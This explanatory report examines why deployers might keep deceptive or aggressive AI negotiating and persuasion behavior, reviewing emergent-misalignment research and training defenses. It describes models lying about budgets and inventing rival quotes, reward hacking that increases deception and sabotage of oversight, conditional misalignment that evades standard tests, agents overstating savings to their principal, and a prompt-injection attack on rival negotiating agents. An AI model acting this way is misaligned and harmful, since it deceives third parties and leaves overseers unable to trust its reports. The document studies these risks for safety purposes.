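# Why a deployer may keep aggressive or deceptive AI behavior after finding that it has spread

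## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies and governments adapt general-purpose AI models to particular jobs, and some of those jobs involve gaining an advantage over someone, such as a supplier, a rival bidder, an undecided voter or a hostile state. Training a model for a narrow job can change how it behaves far outside that job, sometimes for the worse. The claim is that an organization that finds such a change in its own product may have an incentive to keep it, because a fix might weaken the behavior the customer is paying for.

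The claim involves four parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The deployer adapts that model and sells it or puts it to use. A developer that sells its own products is also a deployer. The buyer pays for the behavior and benefits from it. Third parties are the people and organizations subjected to the behavior, who did not choose the product. A manufacturer that builds a negotiating agent for its own purchasing department is both deployer and buyer. A software company that sells the same agent to many manufacturers could lose customers if the agent became less aggressive.

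### How training instills a behavior

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, each pairing a request with the response the trainer wants, which makes similar responses more likely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on about 9,000 conversations in which earlier models had been especially good at shifting people's political opinions, so that the new models would copy what had worked.

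Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring conduct more frequent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer to haggle over consumer goods with this rule:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Here B is the most the buyer may spend, C is the seller's cost and P is the agreed price. When a deal is possible, buying at the seller's cost earns 1 and paying the whole budget earns 0. Walking away also earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. The formula has no term for truthfulness or for how the seller fares. In one test, the trained buyer had $56 to spend on a beauty product listed at $70. It told the seller it could pay no more than $30 and bought the product at that price. Nobody had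 written that false claim into the training, but the formula rewarded low prices, and understating the budget is one way to get them.

### The insecure-code experiment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The idea comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that had a security hole. The user had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant gave no warning. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's answers included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and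 dangerous medical advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment, so bad code alone was not enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference, because an assistant that supplies flawed code to a teacher need not have bad intentions, while one that secretly gives it to an unsuspecting user probably does. This is encouraging for a deployer because it means two models can write the same insecure code but differ in how far the misalignment spreads.

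Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, on the classroom version of the data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they wrapped the same questions in wording that resembled the training requests, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. They call this conditional misalignment, meaning misbehavior that is absent in standard tests and appears when a prompt resembles the training data.

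Percentages like these come from another language model, the judge, because reading thousands of free-form answers by hand is slow. Dubiński and colleagues give GPT-4o the question and the answer, and it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer accords with human values and how coherent it is. They measure coherence because a damaged model may produce gibberish that is neither good nor bad. They drop answers with a coherence of 50 or less and count as misaligned the remaining answers that score under 30 for alignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, checked a judge of this kind against human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, which is high enough for comparing models but too low to trust the score of a single answer.

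A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misconduct have grown. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and thirteen training sets, and reports that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in what they do wrong. The rise was especially consistent for deception, which is also the trait that a buyer of aggressive software is most likely to find useful.

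Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after the fact because the answers were interesting. On those questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A deployer that works with a small model may never see the effect, but one that builds on the largest models, as a seller of capable agents probably would, has more reason to worry about it.

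Reinforcement learning can produce the effect too. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers in fields such as health, law and car repair, and misalignment spread well beyond those fields. They also studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. Reward hacking on real coding problems led to more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not to broad misalignment. A commercial deployer is perhaps more likely to encounter this subtler result than broad misalignment, such as a chatbot that admires dictators.

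### Dominance-oriented behavior in two products

The claim about incentives concerns dominance-oriented behavior, which is behavior trained or selected to win against other parties by pressure, deception, coercion or control. The insecure-code model, by contrast, was not trained to win against anyone.

The first example, used throughout this report, is a purchasing agent. A manufacturer buys an AI agent from a software company to negotiate prices and delivery terms with suppliers in writing. The software company rewarded the agent for results during training, so it opens with extreme offers, invents rival quotes, sets false deadlines, and lets a small supplier believe that the contract is about to go elsewhere. This hard bargaining is the target behavior, meaning the narrow behavior the deployer wants.

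The setting is realistic. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, and Fox Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports on a chatbot that does the same for Walmart. The example assumes the invented quotes. Roughly three quarters of the suppliers who dealt with Walmart's chatbot preferred it to a human negotiator, so automated bargaining does not have to be hostile.

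Training on profit alone does push models toward deception, though. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained a small model to buy or sell in simulated negotiations and rewarded it only for its share of the gains. The trained buyer got better prices, but its honesty fell by 0.35 points on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full candor even against its own interest). Trained sellers' honesty fell by as much as 0.72 points. Five off-the-shelf models scored only a little above 1, the score for technically true but misleading statements, when they knew the other side's limit and the other side did not know theirs. So a deployer starts with a product that already misleads, even before training it for profit.

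The second product is a persuasion chatbot that a campaign or lobby group buys to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues tested such systems on nearly 77,000 British adults. One of their methods shows why the definition covers selection as well as training. They built a separate model to predict how persuasive a reply would be, had the chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to persuade most. Among the open models in the study, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated elections, where a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. Such misconduct appeared even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

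Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When they told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. People were persuaded by the number of factual claims, and accuracy fell as that number rose. If falsehood is a by-product in this sense, a deployer could remove much of it and keep most of the persuasion.

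Entanglement is the degree to which removing the unwanted behavior also removes the target behavior. The persuasion result suggests that entanglement is low. It seems higher in bargaining, where a false statement about one's own limit can directly affect the price. But this isn't settled, because the off-the-shelf models tested by Miceli-Barone and colleagues misled the other side without getting better deals.

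### Whom the spillover reaches

Spillover is the spread of trained behavior to situations or people it was not meant for, including the deployer itself. Emergent misalignment is the form of spillover seen in laboratory experiments. The purchasing agent's lies to suppliers harm third parties, but they are part of the target behavior, so they are not spillover. A deployer could therefore remove all spillover without reducing the harm to suppliers.

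Suppose the manufacturer gives the same agent other work, such as answering customers who want a refund or settling terms with freelance staff. If the agent stalls and misleads them as it misleads suppliers, the spillover has reached other third parties. The manufacturer may dislike this, but it keeps the money it would have paid in refunds. Suppose instead that the agent overstates its savings in reports to the manufacturer's finance department, or conceals a deal that fell through. This spillover harms the manufacturer itself, which then has a reason to act even if it has no concern for others.

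Across twelve combinations of model and training data, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models misbehaved less on questions that were further from the training material in the original model's internal representation (an average rank correlation of −0.73). If bargaining follows the same pattern, spillover is more likely in refund disputes and pay talks than in a request to summarize a memo. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a side effect that would directly hurt the agent's user. Their trained buyer became slightly more willing to believe the seller when neither side knew the other's limit. The shift was only 0.11 points on a five-step scale, but it recurred in about ten separate training runs.

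### The argument in six steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Someone pays for dominance-oriented behavior, because it brings in money, votes or some other advantage.
2. The behavior spreads beyond its intended use.
3. The deployer finds the spread, through tests, complaints or losses of its own.
4. Repair, meaning any change to the model or its training that aims to remove the spillover, also weakens the target behavior.
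5. Most of the harm from the spillover falls on third parties, so the deployer gains little by preventing it.
6. Nobody with the power to force a repair uses it.

If all six hold, a deployer acting only in its own interest keeps the product as it is. The conclusion is that this may happen, not that every deployer will do it.

The first four steps are empirical. Sales figures and experiments can show whether aggression is profitable, whether it spreads, whether tests catch it, and what a repair removes. The last two concern incentives: who bears the cost, and who has both the authority and the will to intervene. A new liability law could make these two steps false even if the technology stayed the same. Detection also depends partly on incentives, because a deployer that would rather not know can test less.

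The claim depends mostly on the step about repair, which can be measured. Retention is the rate of the target behavior after a repair divided by its rate before. If retention is near 1, the manufacturer loses almost nothing by having its agent repaired. If retention is low, the manufacturer has to weigh the bargaining power it would lose against the harm it suffers from the spillover, and a simple formula can express this comparison.

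### The opposing view

There is a good case that the problem mostly corrects itself, partly because spillover is visible. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used a routine judge model to detect dishonesty in their trained negotiators, and a company can run the same check on its own agent's messages. Customers and suppliers also complain.

Repair also appears to take little work. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. On their tests, 200 examples were enough to suppress the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped the training earlier, which is one of several methods that try to separate the wanted trait from the rest. On average, their models had by then acquired 93% of the narrow skill, writing insecure code, and showed no significant broad misalignment. This is close to ideal for a deployer that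 wants to keep an aggressive product and lose only the side effects, and it is the most direct evidence against the step about repair.

Finally, an unreliable product is bad for business. The buyer that Liu and colleagues trained at one stage made opening offers so low that sellers kept walking away, and its score stalled. Further training in pursuit of profit, without any outside pressure, led it to moderate its offers and close deals again.

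That correction worked because a lost deal lowers the score. The score does not fall when a supplier believes an invented quote and signs, or when the finance department gets a flattering report that no one checks against the contracts. The deployer may also fail to see the misbehavior. An agent with conditional misalignment could pass a general safety test and misbehave only in messages that look like a negotiation, so the deployer would have to test it in negotiations, where the deployer expects and wants aggressive conduct.

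## What aggressive and deceptive behavior is worth to a buyer

Experiments on selling, campaigning and bargaining partly support the first step of the argument, that dominance-oriented behavior is worth paying for. Training a model to win usually makes it win more often, and often makes it less honest. But the dishonesty may not be why it wins more. A sales chatbot might do better because it writes livelier text, in which case its owner can remove the false claims and keep the sales. But if a purchasing agent gets low prices by inventing rival quotes, an honest version will probably pay more.

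### Sales pitches, campaign speeches and posts

El and Zou came closest to testing the step directly. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three writing tasks: a sales pitch for an electronics product on Amazon, a short speech for a real congressional candidate, and a social media post about a news article. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

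The model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters who read both versions, wrote down their thoughts and picked the one they would buy, vote for or like. The characters came from a set of short biographies, including that of the fictional Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou trained the models on these choices in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience preferred, discards the other, and trains the model to write more like the winner. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what the 20 characters thought, so that it can learn which parts of a pitch worked. Averaged over the training examples, the two methods minimize these quantities:

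L(rejection) = −log π(m* | a)

L(feedback) = L(rejection) − Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)

Here, a is the source text, m₁ and m₂ are the two versions, m* is the winning version together with the model's reasoning, tᵢ is the opinion of character i, and π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. Neither formula has a term for accuracy.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained original. They report the gain as the trained model's percentage share of the choices minus 50, in percentage points, so a gain of 6 means that it was chosen 56 times out of 100.

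To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each message. For sales pitches, it judged whether the conduct would probably count as unfair or deceptive under consumer law. For speeches and posts, it counted a text as disinformation only if the text contained a number or other quantitative claim that was missing from the source. El and Zou checked 100 verdicts by hand and agreed with most of them. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same model and training.

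| Task and harm | Model | Training | Gain (points) | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | Rejection | +0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | Rejection | +6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | Rejection | +2.41 | 5.70% | 6.97% |
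| | Qwen | Text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | Rejection | +4.16 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | Rejection | +5.44 | 1.66% | 3.97% |
| | Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | Rejection | +2.82 | 7.78% | 6.64% |
| | Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The paper's abstract combines figures from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, while the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. The election figures come from different models. The 4.9% gain in votes is from Llama, and the 22.3% rise in disinformation is from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures come from a single run.

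The relative increases also sound larger than they are. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation was an increase from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in every thousand. Even that difference may be noise, because GPT-4o judged the pitches three times and in two of those runs found the same rate, 2.54%, for the trained and untrained models.

Qwen's posts fit the argument best. With text feedback, the model gained 7.5 points, and the share of posts with an unsupported number almost tripled. Its sales pitches fit badly, since with rejection fine-tuning misrepresentation rose by more than half but the model gained almost nothing. Llama's posts contradict the argument. With text feedback, they became more popular while disinformation fell by more than a quarter, although encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts rose from 0.98% to 1.37%.

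A rough calculation suggests that outright falsehood explains little of the gains. If every pitch GPT-4o flagged were chosen every time instead of half the time, the flagged pitches, 2.6% of the total, would account for 1.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain. For Qwen's posts the limit is 2.4 points out of 7.5. Falsehood could explain more of the election results, where the rates are higher and the gains smaller. The calculation also leaves out exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning it promised "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it claimed silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Vague praise like "high-quality materials" may well increase sales, and a buyer could keep it at little legal risk.

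El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They showed 38 participants who had passed attention checks 49 pairs of descriptions, with one in each pair written before training with text feedback and the other after. Of 925 choices, 520 (56.2%) favored the trained model, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. This is good evidence that the training improves sales text, but much weaker evidence about lying, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained one. The participants also never received a product, so they could not discover that its description was wrong and return the product.

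Results from a second simulated audience further weaken the link between winning and deceiving. El and Zou repeated the experiment with the biographies replaced by bare facts such as age, education and income. The average gains were about as large or larger, but election disinformation did not rise on average. With text feedback in sales, Qwen gained 7.8 points and its misrepresentation rate stayed near 1.2%, while Llama gained slightly less, 7.1 points, and its rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%.

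### Political persuasion

The study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025, provides much stronger evidence than research on simulated voters, who are a weak substitute for real ones. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for two to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured the effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

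Without any training for persuasion, the open models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average. Choosing the most promising of a dozen draft replies increased this by almost a third. The 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest in this test, went from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign can therefore get much of the benefit from a model that is cheap to run. Using an open model also lets it avoid a developer's restrictions. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign speeches, OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the job, though it accepted the sales version.

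The same method had a smaller effect on commercial models, adding 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8. Fine-tuning the open models on earlier successful conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive, and it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. So training on persuasive material does not always reduce accuracy, although the method that made models more persuasive did reduce it.

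Persuasion also rose and accuracy fell after OpenAI itself updated GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed in the training. Instructions had a similar effect. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. When told to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

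The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would have a maximum persuasive effect of 15.9 points. A conversation of that kind contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. But after accounting for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that the inaccurate ones persuaded people any better.

This makes it possible to guess how much persuasion a campaign would lose by making its chatbot honest. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. If the chatbot dropped its false claims without replacing them, it would lose about 2 of the 15.9 points, for a retention of roughly 0.87. If it replaced them with true claims, it might lose nothing. The estimate is rough, because the figure of 0.3 comes from comparing persuasion strategies and nobody has tested it by removing false claims.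 It does suggest that a campaign has little reason to oppose making its chatbot honest.

The value of the persuasion depends on what happens after the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained, so a conversation shortly before an election is worth more than one held months earlier. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behavior as well as opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the chatbot was more persuasive than the people a campaign might otherwise hire. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, while a real campaign first has to get voters to discuss politics with its software.

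Suspicion lowers this value but doesn't eliminate it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less effective at correcting the misconception. The warning also made people less willing to use AI, which could hurt a campaign more, since a chatbot can't persuade people who won't talk to it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent also reduced persuasion, on 60 issues chosen because opinion on them had shifted so much in the original study.

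### Warm and dominant negotiators

Pressure and bluffing should be most useful in bargaining. In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a competition in which people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) analyzes more than 180,000 negotiations between these agents, which haggled over a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job. All the agents used the same underlying model, so the differences between them came from the instructions.

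The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth covers friendliness and concern for the other side, and dominance covers assertiveness and pursuing one's own interest. An agent can score high on both. Dominance in this sense is milder than dominance-oriented behavior, since an agent can be assertive without deceiving or threatening anyone.

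Warm agents closed more deals. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh's account of the published study from MIT's business school, reports that aggressive agents were also more likely to reach an impasse. Warmth was associated with better results on the overall measures. These are correlations between instructions and outcomes, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones.

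Whether dominance pays therefore depends on what a failed negotiation costs. The expected result is:

E = p × v + (1 − p) × a

A purchasing agent's value to a buyer depends on how likely it is to close a deal, what the deal is worth, and what the buyer can get elsewhere if the talks fail. Suppose a warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations and saves $100 on each deal, while a dominant one closes 60% and saves $120. If a failed negotiation saves nothing, the warm agent saves an average of $80 per negotiation and the dominant one $72. If the buyer can still save $70 by turning to another supplier, the dominant agent averages $100 and the warm one $94. The dominant agent can therefore be a good purchase for a company with plenty of suppliers, even if it would be a bad one for a company that depends on a few.

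This may also explain a seemingly contrary result. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and purpose-built statistical agents played the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though the other players often rejected their aggressive offers. Those games had several players, so a rejection by one probably reduced earnings less than it would in talks with a single supplier.

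One agent in the competition resembles the purchasing agent more closely than any merely assertive one does. Its author used prompt injection, which means placing commands in a message so that an AI reading it treats them as instructions. The commands got the other agents to reveal their bargaining positions, and the agent then pressed them for better terms. No agent claimed more value, but this one ranked in the bottom 4% for how happy its counterparts were. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so there is commercial interest in such methods.

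Another agent's results show that little of this hostility was necessary. Its instructions had it prepare at length before each negotiation by working out its own limits and the other side's likely priorities, and resist attempts to extract that information. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were. Better models may make this approach easier. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 matched or beat trained business students in cases from a negotiation course. A manufacturer with access to such a model may gain more from preparation than from threats, though nobody has yet compared the two on real supplier contracts.

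### When the behavior pays

Deception depends on claims that the other side cannot easily check. A supplier cannot easily check the deployer's invented rival quote, because it cannot see the manufacturer's other offers. A false claim about a delivered product is riskier, because the customer can inspect the product. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied AI agents that bid against one another in 50 business scenarios where the parties had different information. As the agents refined their strategies, deceptive ones prevailed.

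Aggressive bargaining works best against counterparts with poor alternatives. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) cites an experiment in which displays of anger won concessions only from such counterparts. In Walsh, Curhan likewise says of the competition that a party with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even when the other side treats it badly. The purchasing agent's hard bargaining should therefore gain the most from small suppliers that depend on the manufacturer, which are also the least able to complain.

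Aggressive or deceptive behavior should be less profitable when the same parties deal repeatedly. A supplier that discovers a manufacturer invented a rival quote last year can ignore the next one, raise its opening price or deceive the manufacturer in return. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) report that agents running simulated vending businesses had 1.65 times the odds of sending a competitor a deceptive, threatening or otherwise improper email if that competitor had recently sent them one. Vaccaro and Curhan note that, among people, a satisfying first negotiation tends to precede better economic results in the next.

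Reputation extends the same effect to strangers if they hear about the behavior. This may happen faster with software than with a human negotiator, because a company that sells one purchasing agent to many manufacturers repeatedly exposes suppliers to the same tactics. A supplier who catches the agent lying for one customer has reason to distrust it when it negotiates for the others. An online marketplace can also impose its own penalty. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) proposes reputation penalties for AI agents that a marketplace could apply even when it cannot establish the facts. Neither reputation nor marketplace penalties do much to discourage lying if the victims never discover it.

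A campaign risks little from its chatbot's falsehoods, because an election is close to a one-off sale and few voters will check 22 claims after a nine-minute chat. It also seems to gain little from them. A manufacturer can gain directly when its AI lies to a supplier about a rival quote, but it usually has to deal with the same suppliers next year. Its incentive to keep the lying is strongest for small, occasional purchases from suppliers it does not expect to need again.

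Evidence is scarcest on how quickly repeat dealings reduce the profit. The MIT competition covered only single encounters, and Vaccaro and Curhan list as an open question whether early gains from dominance shrink as the other side grows resentful. A manufacturer could find out from its own contract renewals, but that takes a year or more, while the savings from the first round appear in its accounts at once.

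## Training in the wanted behavior without the rest

If hard bargaining brings in money, the company that sells the purchasing agent will want to keep it and remove only the side effects. This is easiest to try during training, before there are customers who might object to the change. Whether it can succeed depends on how closely the bargaining and the side effects are linked, which is called their entanglement.

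Two rates measure the effect of a defense against spillover. G is the rate of misaligned answers to general questions, and T is the rate of the target behavior. G₀ and T₀ are the rates after ordinary training, and G₁ and T₁ are the rates after training with the defense.

cut in spillover = 1 − G₁ / G₀

retention = T₁ / T₀

Cut and retention are only informative together. A defense that stops the model from learning anything has a perfect cut but a retention near zero, while doing nothing has a retention of 1 but no cut. Entanglement is high if every method with a large cut also has low retention. One method that does well on both is enough to show that a behavior can be separated from its side effects, even if several others fail.

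### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues summarize the leading explanation for why misbehavior spreads in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). The first of its two parts is that different kinds of misbehavior rely on the same internal mechanisms. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Several teams have found that a trait such as malice corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations shifts them in that direction and makes the model more malicious, while subtracting it makes the model less so. If bad legal advice and general malice lie along the same direction, training that strengthens one will strengthen the other.

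Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, argue that a model needs smaller parameter changes to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned on one topic, and that the general solution is more stable. This makes sense, because a model that gives bad advice only about law has to learn both to give bad advice and to recognize legal questions. Training examples that are all about law never reward it for distinguishing legal questions from others.

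Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule, which controls how fast the parameters change during training, to look for a model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong example. Changing the pace of training on the same data therefore seems unlikely to prevent the spread, at least for a deployer that insists on the best possible fit.

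Li and colleagues dispute the idea that fine-tuned models share one misalignment direction. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical advice and risky financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. When the researchers removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

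Format seems to explain part of this. The medical and financial data both consist of people asking for advice, while the insecure-code data consists of programming tasks. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice without changing the content, and misalignment fell by about half on average. A software company therefore has reason to be wary of a defense built on someone else's misaligned model, because the direction associated with a bargaining agent's misalignment may differ from the one researchers found in models trained on medical advice.

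### Four defenses compared

Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on four sets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. Each set had 5,400 training examples. They measured spillover with the eight questions from the original insecure-code experiment, each in three formats, and the target behavior with 30 questions on the trained topic that the model had not seen. Bad legal advice is not dominance-oriented, but it is a suitable test case because it is a narrow behavior that the trainer wants and that ordinary safety training suppresses.

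After ordinary fine-tuning on the legal data, misaligned answers were about as common on general questions as on legal ones, where the training was meant to produce them. The rates were 25.29% on general questions and 22.73% on legal questions, up from 0.08% and zero before fine-tuning.

**A KL penalty** discourages the model from moving away from its original self. Training minimizes

L = L_CE(θ) + λ · D_KL(θ, θ₀)

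Here θ is the model in training and θ₀ is the original. L_CE is the ordinary training loss, which is low when the model gives the example answers a high probability. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ at 0.1, general misalignment fell from 25.29% to 2.21%, but the target behavior also fell, from 22.73% to 8.73%. This second drop is expected, because the penalty applies to the legal examples themselves and so also opposes the wanted change.

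Adjusting λ does not solve the problem for legal advice. At 0.03, the model kept 86% of the target behavior but also 73% of the spillover. At 0.3, it lost nearly all of both. With insecure code, however, a λ of 0.03 removed 87% of the spillover and kept 97% of the target behavior. Entanglement therefore differs from one behavior to another even when the model and the method are the same. (A related method, which penalizes changes in the activations instead of the output, had almost no effect on spillover.)

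**Persona-vector steering** works in a less obvious way, by making the model more malicious while it trains. The researchers first have the model answer the same questions under an instruction to be evil and an instruction to be helpful. They average the activations h at one layer and take the difference:

e = mean(h under "evil") − mean(h under "helpful")

During training they add this vector to the activations, with α setting its strength:

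h̃ = h + α · e

Researchers add a vector that supplies malice during training, then remove it when training ends. With the vector in place, the parameters don't have to change as much to produce malice. On the legal data, this lowered general misalignment to 1.00%, but only 3.93% of legal answers were still misaligned, probably because removing the vector also removed much of the bad legal advice.

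**Inoculation prompting** does something similar with words. The trainer adds an instruction that permits or requests the bad behavior, so that the model does not treat it as part of its character. Kaczér and colleagues used the sentence "You are an evil, malicious assistant." If x is the user's request, y the bad answer and s the added instruction, ordinary fine-tuning raises the first of these probabilities and inoculation raises the second:

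π(y | x)

π(y | s, x)

If the training prompt tells the model to be evil, bad answers are already likely, so training on them does less to change how the model behaves without that instruction. In the legal case the effect was modest, with general misalignment falling to 16.46% and the target behavior to 18.07%.

**Mixing in safe data** changes the examples instead of the training method. The simplest version adds randomly chosen helpful answers on other subjects. Kaczér and colleagues improved on this by scoring each candidate example d:

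s(d) = (L_mis(d) − L_safe(d)) / (L_safe(d) + ε)

L_safe is the original model's average loss per word fragment on the example's answer. L_mis is the average loss of several models that the researchers had deliberately misaligned, and ε is a small constant that stops very low losses from distorting the ranking. A high score marks an answer that is natural for an aligned model and unnatural for a misaligned one. Refusals crowded the top of the ranking and made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers discarded them. They then added the best-scoring examples, equal to 5% of the training set. General misalignment fell to 0.79%, and 21.73% of legal answers were still misaligned, almost as many as without the defense.

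The table gives the cut in spillover and the retention for all four topics, calculated from the reported rates.

| Defense | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 91%, 0.38 | 92%, 0.69 | 92%, 0.39 | 91%, 0.50 |
| Persona vector | 96%, 0.17 | 99%, 0.57 | 93%, 0.37 | 98%, 0.99 |
| Inoculation prompting | 35%, 0.79 | 51%, 1.01 | 32%, 0.87 | 52%, 1.03 |
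| Selected safe data | 97%, 0.96 | 93%, 1.01 | 95%, 1.08 | 93%, 1.02 |

The last row is strong evidence against the claim that repair must weaken the target behavior. It also fits the explanation about selectivity, because the added examples train the model to behave well on other topics, which the legal examples alone do not. Choosing the examples takes little compute. Kaczér and colleagues estimate about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 80 hours for the hundred fine-tuning runs that could share them. The method also worked for insecure code when the misaligned models used for scoring had been trained only on bad advice, so a deployer may not need a misaligned copy of its own product to choose the data.

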